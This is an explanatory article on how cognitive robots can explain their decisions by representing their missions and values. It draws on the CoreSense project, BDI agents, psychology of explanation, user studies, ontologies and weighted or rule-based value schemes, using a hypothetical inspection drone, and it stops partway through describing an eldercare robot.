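# Explainability and value-oriented situation understanding in cognitive robots

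## Cognitive robots, their missions, and what it means to explain a decision

A cognitive robot chooses its actions by using internal models of its environment, its task and itself. Explainability is its ability to answer people's questions about why it did something or is about to do it. Value-oriented situation understanding, a phrase from the European research project CoreSense, means judging a situation by what it implies for the robot's mission and for what matters in carrying it out. The two ideas belong together if a robot can give people proper reasons for its decisions only when it represents what they sent it to do and what counts as doing it well. Most of the research relevant to whether this is true comes from other fields, namely explainable software agents, human-robot interaction and the alignment of machines with human values.

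### Models, missions and values

Many robots work without an internal model of the world. In their review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2022) distinguish deliberative agents, which plan using a symbolic model of the world, from reactive agents, which meet each stimulus with a simple response and need no model. A vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it bumps into a wall is reactive. Hybrid designs place a planning layer above a reactive one. Many researchers favour them because a robot that stopped to plan would be too slow to dodge a falling crate.

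Sanz et al. (2007), from a Madrid group whose members now work on CoreSense, define a system as cognitive if it exploits models of other systems when it interacts with them. Software that uses a model of a motor to steer that motor would seem to qualify. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, uses a much more demanding description for lay readers, "robots that think like humans".

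A robot's model of itself is easy to overlook. Sanz, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Awareness*, point out that autonomous robots often fail because something has changed in the robot, such as a software fault, and not in its surroundings. A self-model also lets a robot test actions before performing them. Robohub's *robot know thyself* describes a robot that runs its self-model inside a simulation of its surroundings, tries out different actions there, assesses the likely outcome of each for safety, and then performs the one most likely to be safest. People have to choose safety as the criterion beforehand, and it can conflict with the job that most robots also have to do.

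In a hypothetical mission, a drone must photograph ten pipe joints. Wind has drained its battery, and a worker is standing under the planned route. The drone can keep to the route, make a detour and skip two joints, or fly home early.

The drone's *mission* is assigned from outside and includes the goals, the limits and the conditions of success. *Values* are the considerations used to judge outcomes as better or worse, such as people's safety, coverage of the task, or privacy. If an order to photograph ten joints does not specify how much a missing photograph matters compared with a risk to someone on the ground, the mission alone does not determine whether the drone should take the direct route or the detour. A *valuing* is a preference, derived from values, between particular options in a particular situation, such as preferring the detour to the direct route with this battery and this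 worker.

Readers who know some machine learning will have met the word "value" in another sense. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the value function estimates how much reward is still to come. For a state s it is usually written

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over whatever may happen if the program goes on behaving as it does. V is a forecast, and it can only forecast what the designers chose to reward. Suppose they reward the drone for each photograph and for nothing else. Then, as long as the battery lasts, the direct route has a higher V than the detour, worker or no worker. If they also subtract something for flying over people, V falls on the direct route, but it is still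 one number in which coverage and safety have already run together. Nobody could tell from the number alone which of the two had moved it.

Several people may have a stake in what the drone does. Sado and colleagues list the human roles around a robot as supervisor, operator, mechanic, bystander and teammate. When discussing explanation, we can use *operator* for both the supervisor and the operator, because either may have to decide whether the robot continues. The operator is then anyone who assigns the mission, supervises it or can stop it. The worker under the route is a bystander who has no say over the mission and could be harmed most by it.

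*Alignment* means that the robot pursues what the people it serves want it to pursue. This requires more than obedience. A drone that flies straight over the worker to collect its ten photographs may follow its written orders exactly and still do something its operator would have forbidden.

### What the robot makes of its situation

A robot has to know what is going on before it can weigh anything. The standard account of *situation awareness* comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied how pilots and other operators keep track of fast-changing events. She divided it into three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. The drone perceives a battery reading, a wind speed and a human shape on the ground. It comprehends that the remaining charge is not enough for the full route and that the shape is a person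 it could hit if it fell. It then projects where the charge will run low and whether the worker will still be there when it arrives.

Endsley's scheme described people, but roboticists have since applied it to machines. In *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, comprehension includes working out what is safe, what is risky and what needs attention. Projection covers human actions, the robot's own motions and emerging hazards. Each level depends on the one below, so good projection is of little use to a robot if its estimate of its own position is wrong. The same work cites NASA's 2005 DART mission, in which an autonomous spacecraft failed to maintain accurate navigation data while approaching another satellite and collided with it.

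Another project, SymAware, divides situational awareness differently. It is one of eight projects on awareness that the European Innovation Council selected after a call in June 2021; CoreSense is not among them. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of SymAware's architecture, whose situational-awareness block has four parts: the current state, the intentions of other agents, the uncertainty in the information, and the risk. Uncertainty deserves its own part because a drone that is unsure whether the shape below is a worker or a tarpaulin faces a different decision from one that is sure. Risk is the closest of the four to a value, because something is a risk only if it threatens what somebody wants to protect.

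A robot could have all of this and still lack a way to choose. The drone may know that the direct route passes over a person and that the detour would mean missing two photographs, but have no basis for judging which is worse. Value-oriented situation understanding adds that judgement, at least in the ordinary sense of the words; CoreSense has its own formal definition of understanding.

A robot also needs a way to choose actions based on the information it has. According to Sado and colleagues, the most widely used design for deliberative agents is the *BDI agent*, a program that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. These are entries in a computer's memory, named after concepts from everyday psychology. Beliefs are the program's current information about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has adopted. In outline, the program repeatedly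 updates its beliefs from the sensors, checks which goals it can still reach, commits to a plan, and carries out the next step.

The drone's beliefs would include the low battery and the worker's position, and its desires would include photographing every joint, keeping clear of people and getting home. It cannot satisfy all of these desires, so the program has to choose a plan, such as the detour, which remains its intention until something changes. This design is attractive for explanation because the program stores the beliefs, desires and intention behind a choice separately, where a second program can find them and put them into words. A purely reactive drone that swerved away from any warm object beneath it would also have avoided the worker, but it would have had no record of a goal or plan to explain the swerve.

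### Answers to the question "why?"

Much of the research on explainable AI tries to identify what in the input led a trained network to its output. Sado and colleagues call this data-driven explanation and distinguish it from goal-driven explanation, which explains the behaviour of a robot or agent to a lay user. For example, an engineer may want to know which pixels made the drone's camera software report a person, while the operator is more likely to want to know why two joints are missing from the survey.

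In the goal-driven sense, an *explanation* answers a person's question about why the robot did or will do something. For example, the drone gives an explanation when it tells the operator that it left the route because a worker was standing underneath.

A *justification* also shows why the action was better than its alternatives according to stated values. The drone justifies the detour if it answers that the direct route would have put a person at risk, that flying home would have lost more photographs, and that it ranks people's safety first and coverage second. Because the answer includes this ranking, an operator who disagrees with it can dispute it specifically.

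A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this rather than that?" If someone asks the drone why it made the detour rather than flying home, it replies that it had enough charge for the shorter survey and the return. If they ask why it didn't keep to the route, it would have to mention the worker. The action is the same in both cases, but the answer depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind.

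A *faithful explanation* reports the factors that actually produced the decision. If the drone skipped two joints because a low-battery rule fired, but tells the operator that it did so to protect the worker, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible. Any of the other kinds of explanation can be faithful or unfaithful. Developers may be tempted to do without faithfulness partly for practical reasons. The post-hoc techniques that Sado and colleagues describe do not necessarily follow the reasoning that led to the decision, so developers can move them from one kind of robot to another. A post-hoc explanation may be correct, but the operator cannot tell from its wording.

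The word "explanation" has another meaning in work on goal-driven autonomy, which can mislead readers. There, an agent produces an explanation for itself when events depart from its plan. Sado and colleagues describe one such system, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which its developers built in a simulated setting. Its planner produces a series of actions and the states expected to result from them. A controller compares those expectations with what it observes. When they don't match, it generates a hypothesis about the hidden cause and forms new goals to suit. A drone designed this way would notice its battery draining faster than expected, infer a headwind and adopt the goal of a shorter flight. This is closer to diagnosis than to answering an operator's question, though it may supply good material for an answer.

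Sado and colleagues use the example of a robot that explores a site and then attends a debriefing with its human supervisor. To explain its decisions fully, the robot should be able to state which alternatives it considered while planning, which actions it carried out and why, where events diverged from the plan, and how it adapted. A robot that keeps only its latest sensor readings and its next motor command can provide almost none of this information.

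### CoreSense

"Value-oriented situation understanding" is a phrase from the CoreSense project. In the objective published on CORDIS, the project's partners attribute the problems of reliability, resilience and trust in autonomous robots to the robots' lack of understanding of what is happening around them and of their own role in it. They add that machine learning is not addressing the problem well. That judgement comes from a proposal for a 2021 funding call and has held up only in part, since the publications listed on the project's CORDIS page include a 2025 paper on personalised explainable robots that use large language models.

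The partners promised a theory of understanding, a theory of awareness, reusable ROS software for applying the theories in real robots, and three demonstrations. ROS is a widely used open-source framework for programming robots. According to the *CoreSense* page of CIIRC CTU, the participating Prague institute, the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid coordinates the project, which has a budget of about €5.4 million. The other members are Delft University of Technology, the German research organisation Fraunhofer, the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, the Barcelona robot maker PAL Robotics, Irish Manufacturing Research and the Czech Technical University in Prague.

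Each demonstration has its own testbed. PAL Robotics' *CoreSense* page describes a factory setting with mobile manipulators (robot arms on moving bases) and large parts, a team of drones on an industrial inspection mission, and social robots in homes. SAM XL's *Explainable AI for robots* page describes the factory task as quality inspection, where a robot has to cope with changed locations, new tools and unexpected defects. The invented drone above has a job much like the inspection team's, but it flies alone.

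CIIRC CTU dates the CoreSense project from October 2022 to September 2026, so by the original plan it has just ended. SAM XL gives 2020 as the start, but the Commission's record in CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, begins on 1 October 2022. The project was still active in spring 2026, when it scheduled a general meeting near Madrid for 27 and 28 May. New versions of both theories were due in the final month, and no formal close or extension was known by early October.

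The objective includes a demonstration of human alignment but none of explainability. The social robots are supposed to show alignment, as the drones are to show resilience and the factory robots flexibility. Explainability appears only in the last sentence of the objective, as one of three things that an architecture "supporting value-oriented situation understanding and self-awareness" would improve, along with flexibility and resilience. The partners did plan a software module for explanation, alongside others for navigation, diagnosis and reconfiguration. But the objective contains no argument that a robot which judges situations by its values will be better at explaining what it does.

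## Why a robot's reasons include its mission and values

Psychology and research on software agents supply the pieces of the argument missing from CoreSense's objective:

1. People explain deliberate action by giving the agent's reasons, which are its beliefs, its desires and what the psychologist Bertram Malle calls its valuings.
2. Someone who asks a robot why it chose a course of action usually wants reasons of the same kind.
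3. Beliefs and sensor readings alone do not show why one option beat another.
4. A faithful answer therefore has to draw on the mission and the values that decided the matter.

A good deal of evidence supports the claim about people. Whether the rest follows depends mostly on which questions people ask the robot.

### Reasons and causes

People judge whether a behaviour was intentional before they explain it. According to Malle's *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005), they count an action as intentional if the agent wanted some outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to perform the action, had the skill to do so, and was aware of doing it. They explain unintentional behaviour by causes, as when a gust makes a drone lose height. For intentional action they usually give reasons, which are the mental states on which the agent based its decision. In a 1999 study of 20 behaviours, ratings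 of how intentional each one was predicted whether explainers gave causes or reasons, with a correlation of at least 0.90.

People usually explain an intentional action by giving the agent's reasons. Malle estimates that reasons make up about 80% of these explanations. People may also mention what lay behind the reasons (Anne invited Ben to dinner because she is friendly) or what made success possible (she hit her free throws because she had practised all week).

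A reason has to be the agent's own and make the action sensible. "She thought she was late for class" explains why someone rushed off even if she had plenty of time. Similarly, a drone that mistook a tarpaulin for a worker would give its true reason if it reported a person under its route. People seem to care about how well a reason supports the action. In one experiment by Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni, participants compared explanations that differed in what someone knew, and they appeared to judge them only on this support.

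Malle (2000), in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, gives researchers rules for telling types of reason apart. Desires can be fulfilled and beliefs can be true or false, but neither applies to valuings, such as liking the music or enjoying skiing. To check that something is a reason, the researcher adds "and that was her reason for choosing to" and sees whether the sentence still makes sense. Eating too many cherries is not a reason for having a stomach ache under this test, because people don't choose to have stomach aches.

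Malle's theory supports the argument less directly than it seems to. Enjoying skiing is very different from ranking people's safety above photographs. The coding scheme also separates a person's lasting attitudes and values from reasons, treating them as stable states that may underlie reasons. These attitudes and values count as reasons only if the agent had them in mind when deciding. A value can therefore shape an action without being one of the agent's reasons. The same could be true of a robot whose programmer cared about safety but did not represent it in the program.

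People also leave out what the listener can fill in. Someone who says "she thought she was late", for example, doesn't add that she wanted to be on time. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which presents Malle's model to AI researchers, reports that people favour desires over beliefs in explanations and omit beliefs that are already clear to the person asking. People can leave things out with each other because they want many of the same things. An operator who is new to a drone has much less basis for inferring its priorities, and may need to be told ones that a human colleague could leave unsaid.

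### What people ask of robots

There is less evidence that people want the same kind of answer from a machine. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) cites earlier work in which people explained robots' behaviour by beliefs and desires, and *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, 2025) reports the finding stated in its title. But both findings concern the explanations people give, and the questions they would ask a robot in the middle of a job could be different.

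*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, 2017) gives plausible but hypothetical examples. In one, a passenger wants to know why a self-driving car took an unfamiliar turn. In another, a commander asks a military robot to justify abandoning one high-priority goal for another. The commander is probably not asking for sensor readings.

The argument depends only on the questioner wanting an explanation in terms of purposes. It does not show that robots have purposes in the way people do. Such an explanation is faithful only if something inside the robot functioned as a belief, a goal or a priority when it made the choice.

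### Three answers from the drone

Suppose the inspection drone has taken the detour, and its operator asks why two joints are missing from the survey.

A drone asked why it took a detour could report its sensor states: low battery, headwind, and a person detected below the planned route. All of this may be true, but a second drone with identical readings, built to put coverage first, would have flown straight on. The readings therefore cannot account for the difference in what the drones did. The operator learns what the drone detected but has to guess why it responded with a detour.

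The drone could instead report its goal of photographing the pipe joints, but this is hardly better, because that goal favours the direct route. If it adds that it had a second goal of keeping clear of people, the operator can see why it left the route. But the second goal doesn't fully explain what the drone did, because flying home would also have kept it clear of people.

An answer that gives the goals and their ranking supplies the missing information. The table shows the choice and adds the drone's own survival as a third thing someone might care about.

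| Option | Photographs | Worker at risk | Danger to the drone | Ranking that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | Most | Yes | Highest | Coverage first |
| Detour | Fewer | No | Moderate | People's safety first, then coverage |
| Fly home early | Fewest | No | Lowest | The drone's survival first |

Each option is the best choice under some ranking. Even with exact figures in the middle columns, a reader would still need to know which ranking the drone used to understand why it took the detour.

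Safety can be a limit on the drone's options rather than a value it weighs. If the mission order forbids flying over people, the drone can explain why it ruled out the direct route by citing the order and the worker's position. That limit and the drone's belief about where the worker is explain much of the decision. But two permitted options remain, and the drone still needs a reason to prefer taking eight photographs to landing early.

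### Experiments on beliefs and goals

Researchers have tested which reasons people like software agents to give, but mostly without including values. The early work comes from the Netherlands. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (2010), by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, describes three studies of virtual characters for training. They modelled each character's task as a tree, with the main goal at the top, subgoals below it, and actions at the bottom. Conditions on the branches serve as beliefs. The program can explain an action by citing the goal directly above it, a goal further up, the belief that triggered it, or the character's next action.

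In one study, eight Royal Netherlands Navy instructors played through a fire on board a ship and then explained 12 of the characters' actions as they would to trainees. They gave 88 explanations, of which 62 contained one element and 26 contained two. The researchers classified every element as a belief (52) or a goal (62), but did not claim that this was the only possible classification. When the instructors chose from ready-made explanations, they mostly picked goals, which made up 72% of the choices for actions performed in a fixed order and 83% for actions that were all necessary but could come in any order.

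In the next study, 20 people who knew nothing about firefighting chose explanations for 16 actions of a leading firefighter. These participants tended to choose beliefs. They chose the belief that triggered the action 97% of the time when the action depended on a condition, and 85% of the time when the firefighter had to do exactly one of several things. Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer also published this study separately in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010).

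Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers prefer beliefs because beliefs are harder to guess than goals. That may be right, but the two groups also judged different kinds of action. The Navy study included no conditional actions and no choices between alternatives. For actions in a fixed order, which both groups judged, instructors chose beliefs 28% of the time and newcomers 34%, a small difference.

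The 85% figure need not count against the third premise, even though these people saw a choice between alternatives and wanted a belief to explain it. In these models, conditions alone determined the choice and every alternative served the same goal, so only the belief distinguished one alternative from another. The paper illustrates how uninformative such a goal can be: "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop." If people want whichever factor made the difference, they should want the ranking when two options differ only in what they sacrifice. None of the three studies tested that.

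The last of them had 30 people judge a virtual cook making pancakes. Each participant rated one type of explanation from 1 to 5, with ten people per type. The goal directly above the action scored between 2.9 and 3.2 on average, and the belief between 2.4 and 2.8. The goal scored higher even for choices between alternatives, which goes against the firefighting result. All the ratings were middling, perhaps because each explanation contained only one element. When participants could build their own explanation from the tree, they picked 1.7 elements on average. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues concluded in their slides on the experiment, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, that every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal above it. The default advice in the guidelines is to give the goal together with the belief.

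Kopecka and colleagues tested this advice on a much larger group. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed answers from 468 people in the UK, who read about 28 actions of a household robot. Participants rated the usefulness of one explanation for each action from 1 to 7. The explanation gave a belief (the robot prepared a meal because it was close to a usual mealtime), a goal, or both, or it just restated the action. Everyone rated seven explanations of each type, so the total for each type could range from 7 to 49.

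The median was 42 for belief and goal together, 38 for a belief alone, 36 for a goal alone and 20 for a restatement. The difference between a belief alone and a goal alone was not statistically significant. The combined explanation did best, or tied for best, with 64% of participants. This fits the guidelines well, though part of the combined explanations' lead may come from containing more information than a belief or a goal alone. The participants also never met a robot.

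These studies also measured what people found useful, which is not the same as what helped them. Sado and colleagues describe work by Hase and Bansal, who tested whether explanations helped people predict what an agent would do next. They found that the explanations people rated as good did not necessarily improve those predictions.

Nearly all of this concerns beliefs and goals. The main exception is a survey in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023). Its participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. The result is encouraging for the argument, but people preferring to hear about values doesn't show that a faithful answer requires them.

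### Could an outside program do the explaining?

A person who watches the drone swerve can explain the swerve without examining the drone's internal workings. A second program could do the same by learning which situations lead to which manoeuvres and describing the pattern. On this view, the robot itself does not need to represent anything.

In *Explaining Explaining* (2024), Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues criticize machine learning for redefining explanation. They quote a 2021 *Science* article in which Babic and others write that after-the-fact rationales are "not necessarily the actual reasons behind" a model's predictions. In their view, systems that are to explain themselves must "first of all understand what they are doing".

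Harbers and colleagues show why behaviour alone is a poor guide to a character's reasons. They describe a character whose goal tree could place the same action under either of two goals. The character behaves identically in both versions, but the explanation differs because the goal does. They also mention Debrief, an older system that inferred what a virtual character must have believed without access to its actual beliefs. The same problem arises with the drone, since either a low-battery rule or a rule about people could produce the detour, and an observer on the ground would see the same flight path.

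A program with better access could rerun the decision in simulation, once without the worker and once with a full battery. If the detour disappears only when the worker is removed, the drone took it because of the worker, and the program can faithfully report this even though nothing in the drone is labelled "safety". The explainer can therefore be outside the robot, but the test works only because something in the drone makes its choices depend on people in this way, and it reveals that dependence one case at a time.

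Nirenburg and colleagues' demonstration supports only part of their case. A man named Danny asks a simulated drone and ground vehicle to find his lost keys. Before planning the search, the ground vehicle checks whether it has information on the type of object, what the keys look like and where Danny last saw them, and it asks him about the last two. On-screen panels show its agenda and its reasoning in English, so an onlooker can follow what the robots are trying to do and why they ask their questions. But searching for keys involves little conflict between values, so the demonstration shows that the robots can represent a mission but shows little about values. The paper reports no test with users. Its claim that generative AI will remain unexplainable is a prediction, and robots with neural controllers will need separate treatment.

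### Values that exist only in the designer's head

A drone's developers might write a rule that makes it plan a new path whenever a person is within five metres of the current one. The rule reflects the developers' concern for safety without mentioning it, and the drone behaves accordingly. It is not obvious what the drone would gain from representing safety as a value itself.

A robot with only a handful of rules might gain nothing from including its mission and values in its reasons. Its developers can write the explanation beforehand, for example that a drone avoids people because the developers put safety first. That explanation is true if they made the rule for that reason. In Malle's terms, it is closer to the history behind a reason than to a reason, but most operators would probably accept it.

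The drone may have one rule about people, another about reserve charge and a third about minimum coverage, written by different developers in different years. When these rules conflict, which one the drone follows may depend on the order in which the program checks them. That order amounts to a ranking of values, and possibly nobody chose it. If so, the developers would have to read the code to explain the detour.

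Designers of expert systems, which gave advice by applying stored rules, ran into a related problem decades ago. According to Harbers and colleagues, the lesson was that a system has to contain the information its explanations need, even if it could behave correctly without it. They apply this to virtual characters by suggesting extra background beliefs that make the characters' explanations more informative. A character always holds these beliefs, so they never affect what it does.

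Value labels seem harmless in a lesson on firefighting but could be misleading in a robot. If developers label a drone "safety first" but its route planner never uses the label, any explanation that cites the label as the reason for a detour is unfaithful. Developers might also change the planner later and forget to update the label.

A value can be a robot's reason even if somebody else supplied it. Similarly, an employee can give a company's safety policy as a reason for a choice without having written it, provided that the policy guided the choice.

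### Debugging and accidents

Engineers looking for a fault often don't need reasons. If a rotor fails and the drone drops onto the pipe, they may find everything they want to know in a record of voltages and motor speeds. Nobody chose the fall, so by Malle's account a cause is the right kind of explanation. The same is true of a spacecraft that loses track of its position and hits its target.

But some accidents begin with a choice. Suppose the drone had kept to the direct route and run out of charge above the worker. The log shows that it detected a person, kept its course, and lost power two minutes later. An investigator will want to know why the program kept its course after detecting the person. If it scored the routes to compare them, a full trace would include the scores and the weights behind them. Those weights express values as numbers, such as how many photographs the program would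 give up to avoid a given risk to a person. If the log leaves them out, the investigator can't tell from it why the program chose the direct route.

A causal trace can be enough for an accident investigation, but when the accident involved a choice, a complete trace includes the robot's values. Developers sometimes also want those values in a plainer form. Broekens and colleagues list debugging among the uses of agents that can put their reasoning into words.

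### Which questions need values

The conclusion holds for questions about choices that the robot's orders left open. For example, a commander might ask why a robot gave up one important goal for another, or an operator might ask why the drone made a detour rather than flying home.

Many "why" questions can be answered without citing the robot's values. The answer to "Why did you turn back?" may need only a battery reading and a limit in the mission order, if the limit left no alternative. Nirenburg and colleagues point out that it would be pointless to ask a robot exactly how it extends its arm.

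Diagnosing unexpected events, the kind of explanation ARTUE produces, does not require values either. In *Towards an Explanation Generation System for Robots*, Meadows, Sridharan and Colaco (2016) describe a robot waiter that goes to the entrance to seat two regular guests and finds nobody there. It infers that they have left. Then it sees them sitting at a table and has to revise its guess. Another waiter may have seated them, or they may have had a reservation. The robot needs to know how restaurants work to reach these explanations, but not whether losing a customer is worse than serving a cold meal.

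A robot's explanation need not always mention its values, even when they decided what it did. If an operator knows that a drone puts people first, "there was a worker under the route" is enough. The drone's ranking of values becomes important when the operator doesn't know it, or is surprised by its result, and asks a follow-up question.

A robot can have values built in without storing them in a form it can inspect. One drone might have a written list that ranks people's safety above coverage. A second might have the same ranking implicit in the order of its rules, and a third might have learned a single score that combines safety and coverage. All three could fly the same detour, but only the first has a ranking that its explanation software can look up and report. For the other two, engineers would have to reconstruct the ranking from the code or from repeated simulations, and they might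 not fully succeed with the learned score.

The general argument shows only that the values must be somewhere in the system. The case for storing them in readable form is more practical and depends on who needs the answer and how soon. If the operator reviews the survey the next day, an engineer with access to the code may be able to explain the missing joints. If the operator has a minute to decide whether to stop the drone, or changes the drone's priorities between missions, the drone must be able to look up and report its current ranking.

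## How missions and values are written into a robot

A drone can look up its ranking of values only if somebody has stored one. Developers' methods for storing values are newer and more varied than their well-tested methods for storing missions. The method they choose for values affects both what the robot does and what it can say about its actions afterwards.

### Goals, limits and conditions of success

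A usable record of the drone's pipe survey would contain a goal (photograph ten joints), limits (keep a reserve of charge, stay below a certain height) and conditions for success. The drone uses the success conditions to determine when it may stop. They also determine whether eight sharp photographs count as success or failure, which an operator needs to know before asking why two are missing.

A planner then splits the goal into smaller ones. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (Aguado, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called OUR-K that divides a delivery into subtasks, such as going to the right place and finding the object, and then into simple behaviours, such as "go to" and "recognise object". Like the goal trees of the virtual firefighters, this breakdown can be used to answer easy "why" questions, but it doesn't help when two branches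 need the same limited battery power.

The CoreSense-supported paper *A Methodology for Designing Knowledge-Driven Missions for Robots* (GP-Lenza, DR.Pita-Romero and colleagues, 2024) works through a whole drone mission. Its method has five steps. Designers define the starting conditions and desired outcome, break the mission into subtasks with inputs and outputs, and put the subtasks in a workable order. They then decide how to represent the inputs and outputs in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as nodes for things and labelled links for the relations between them. Finally, they write the mission as a program that queries the graph.

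The test case is a search for a missing person by two drones, flown only in a simulator. The graph has nodes for the drones, their batteries, the person, the home stations and each drone's status, such as flying or landed. The link between a drone and the person is "looking for" until the drone has "located" them, and the link between a drone and its battery is "high", "medium" or "low". Small programs called extractors turn raw data, such as a voltage, into these words, so an operator who queries the graph gets an answer in ordinary terms. However, a designer chooses the voltage at which "medium" becomes "low", and that threshold is recorded only in the extractor.

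The mission program links the facts to actions. If the battery is low, the drone returns home. If it has located the person, it sends the position. If two drones are close, one moves away. Some of these choices are left unexplained. In the written description of the mission, a drone with a low battery makes an emergency landing, but under the table of rules it returns home. Landing at once lowers the risk of a crash, while flying home makes the drone easier to recover. Choosing between them requires a preference, which the graph does not contain because it has no nodes for values.

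The rule about distance raises a similar problem. A drone that finds the person waits for the other to join it, so a successful mission ends with the two drones "close", which is also the condition for moving apart. The program may handle this well enough by ordering the actions correctly, but an operator could not learn from the graph why meeting up took priority over keeping apart. GP-Lenza and colleagues name explainability as one of their goals but report no test in which anyone asked the drones for an explanation.

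### Ontologies

The knowledge graph describes one mission, whereas an *ontology* is a formal vocabulary that many missions can share. It defines classes of things, their properties and the relations between them, so that a program can infer facts that nobody entered.

Aguado and colleagues illustrate this with a factory. In the ontology, robots may enter production zones, and an assembly zone is a kind of production zone. When someone adds an assembly zone to the map, the robot can infer that it may go there. Offices and the control room lack this permission, so the robot treats them as off limits. If asked why it took a longer route, the robot could answer that the shorter one went through the control room, where robots may not go.

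Whether the robot can infer that the control room is forbidden depends on the language it reasons in. In Prolog, an older logic programming language, anything missing from the store counts as false, so a room without the property is forbidden. In OWL, the web ontology language that almost all the surveyed systems use, sometimes together with Prolog, a missing fact is unknown. A robot that reasons in OWL alone could not conclude that an unlabelled room is forbidden unless its developers said so or added a rule that treats unknown rooms as closed.

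An ontology can also store the purpose of a component or task. In TOMASys, one of the surveyed frameworks, designers record the functions a robot needs for its mission and the components that can provide them. If one component fails, a supervising program looks for another way to provide the same function. Aguado and colleagues are extending this approach with an ontology that links components, capabilities, goals and values. They want it to show which performance measures a repair would affect and which stakeholders should be told about it.

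Aguado and colleagues searched the literature in 2022, reviewed 32 articles in depth, and found that descriptions of tasks and goals usually left out how well the user expected the robot to perform. For example, they left out required levels of safety and the amount of energy beyond which a task is no longer worth doing. Most systems could answer queries about their operation, but Aguado and colleagues call this a shallow form of explainability that depends on the user's ability to understand the reply. The gap may have narrowed since the survey, which predates work such as *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025), on personal service robots.

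One surveyed system, OCRA, comes closer to what an operator needs. It covers robots that share a task with a person, such as filling the compartments of a tray. Its designers tested it against competency questions, which an ontology must be able to answer. The robot can report its current plan and goal, and its plan before and after a change. OCRA also represents safety requirements and a measure of risk. CoreSense uses competency questions too, and according to CORDIS, the project's deliverables include a set of them in English and in formal logic, with detailed proofs of the answers.

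### Weights

The simplest way to store values is to give each one a number. If vᵢ(a) measures how well action a does on value i, and wᵢ is the weight of that value, the robot picks the action with the highest total:

U(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

When the results are uncertain, it averages the total over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.

Suppose the inspection drone earns one point for each photograph and loses five for flying over a person. A detour around the worker would mean missing two photographs, so the drone takes it. On another pipe, where the detour would mean missing six, the same drone would fly over the worker, although nobody has changed its values. With these weights, the drone will fly over a person whenever doing so gains it more than five photographs.

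If designers raise the penalty to a million points, on most missions the drone will behave as if safety came first. But it will still trade safety for photographs if the penalty applies to hitting someone and the drone multiplies it by the chance of doing so. At a chance of one in a million, the expected loss is one point, the value of one photograph. Accepting that risk isn't obviously a mistake, since people accept tiny risks to others whenever they drive to the shops, and a robot that accepted none would be useless.

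A weighted sum makes some explanations easy. The drone can report how much each value contributed to its decision and what would have changed that decision. For example, it would have kept to the route if the detour had meant giving up more than five photographs. Explaining why the penalty is five and not fifty is much harder, because the number doesn't record why it was chosen.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects more broadly to programs that infer people's values from their behaviour. People value some things for the sake of others, and a single measure of how much someone values an outcome loses this hierarchy. A program would also need to represent why people value the outcome. The objection is strongest against a robot that stores only a total score. A drone that stores each term of the sum separately can at least report that safety decided its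 choice, but it still can't explain what a given safety margin is for.

### Priority orders and limits

The alternative is to forbid the trade. A hard constraint removes some options before the robot compares the rest. If c(a) is coverage and r(a) is the risk to people, the drone solves

maximise c(a) among the actions with r(a) ≤ r_max

and no number of photographs can bring back a route that exceeds the limit. The factory robot's forbidden rooms work in the same way. The explanation is short and stays the same from one mission to the next: the direct route was not allowed.

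A strict priority order is slightly different. The drone compares two options on safety first and looks at coverage only if they tie:

a is better than b if s(a) > s(b), or if s(a) = s(b) and c(a) > c(b)

Taken literally, this would keep the drone on the ground forever, because not flying is always a little safer than flying. For the drone to do any work, designers have to choose a limit below which differences in safety count as ties.

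A drone with a risk limit ignores any risk below it, so it will accept any permitted amount for one more photograph. It will also refuse to exceed the limit, even if the photograph would reveal a crack that threatens a whole neighbourhood. Sometimes no option satisfies every limit. A drone with a failing battery over a crowd has to come down somewhere, and a list of prohibitions gives it no way to choose the least bad place. Like the weight, the limit needs a justification, though it is often enough that the regulator set it.

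Designers can combine limits and weights by setting limits on what nobody may trade away and weights on the rest. When an operator asks why a photograph is missing, the robot should then explain whether a limit or the weights ruled out the direct route. If it was the weights, the operator may want to change them, but if it was a limit, giving photographs more weight would make no difference.

### Duties in an eldercare robot

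Neither form leaves much room for case-by-case judgement. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot that assists an elderly patient and gets its values from an ethicist's judgements of particular cases. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage the patient if they have been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to its waiting position to look for a task.

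The robot first reduces its surroundings to ten yes-or-no perceptions, which together make up the *situation*. In the main example, it is time for the medication, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The other six are false, including the perception that the robot has already warned the patient.

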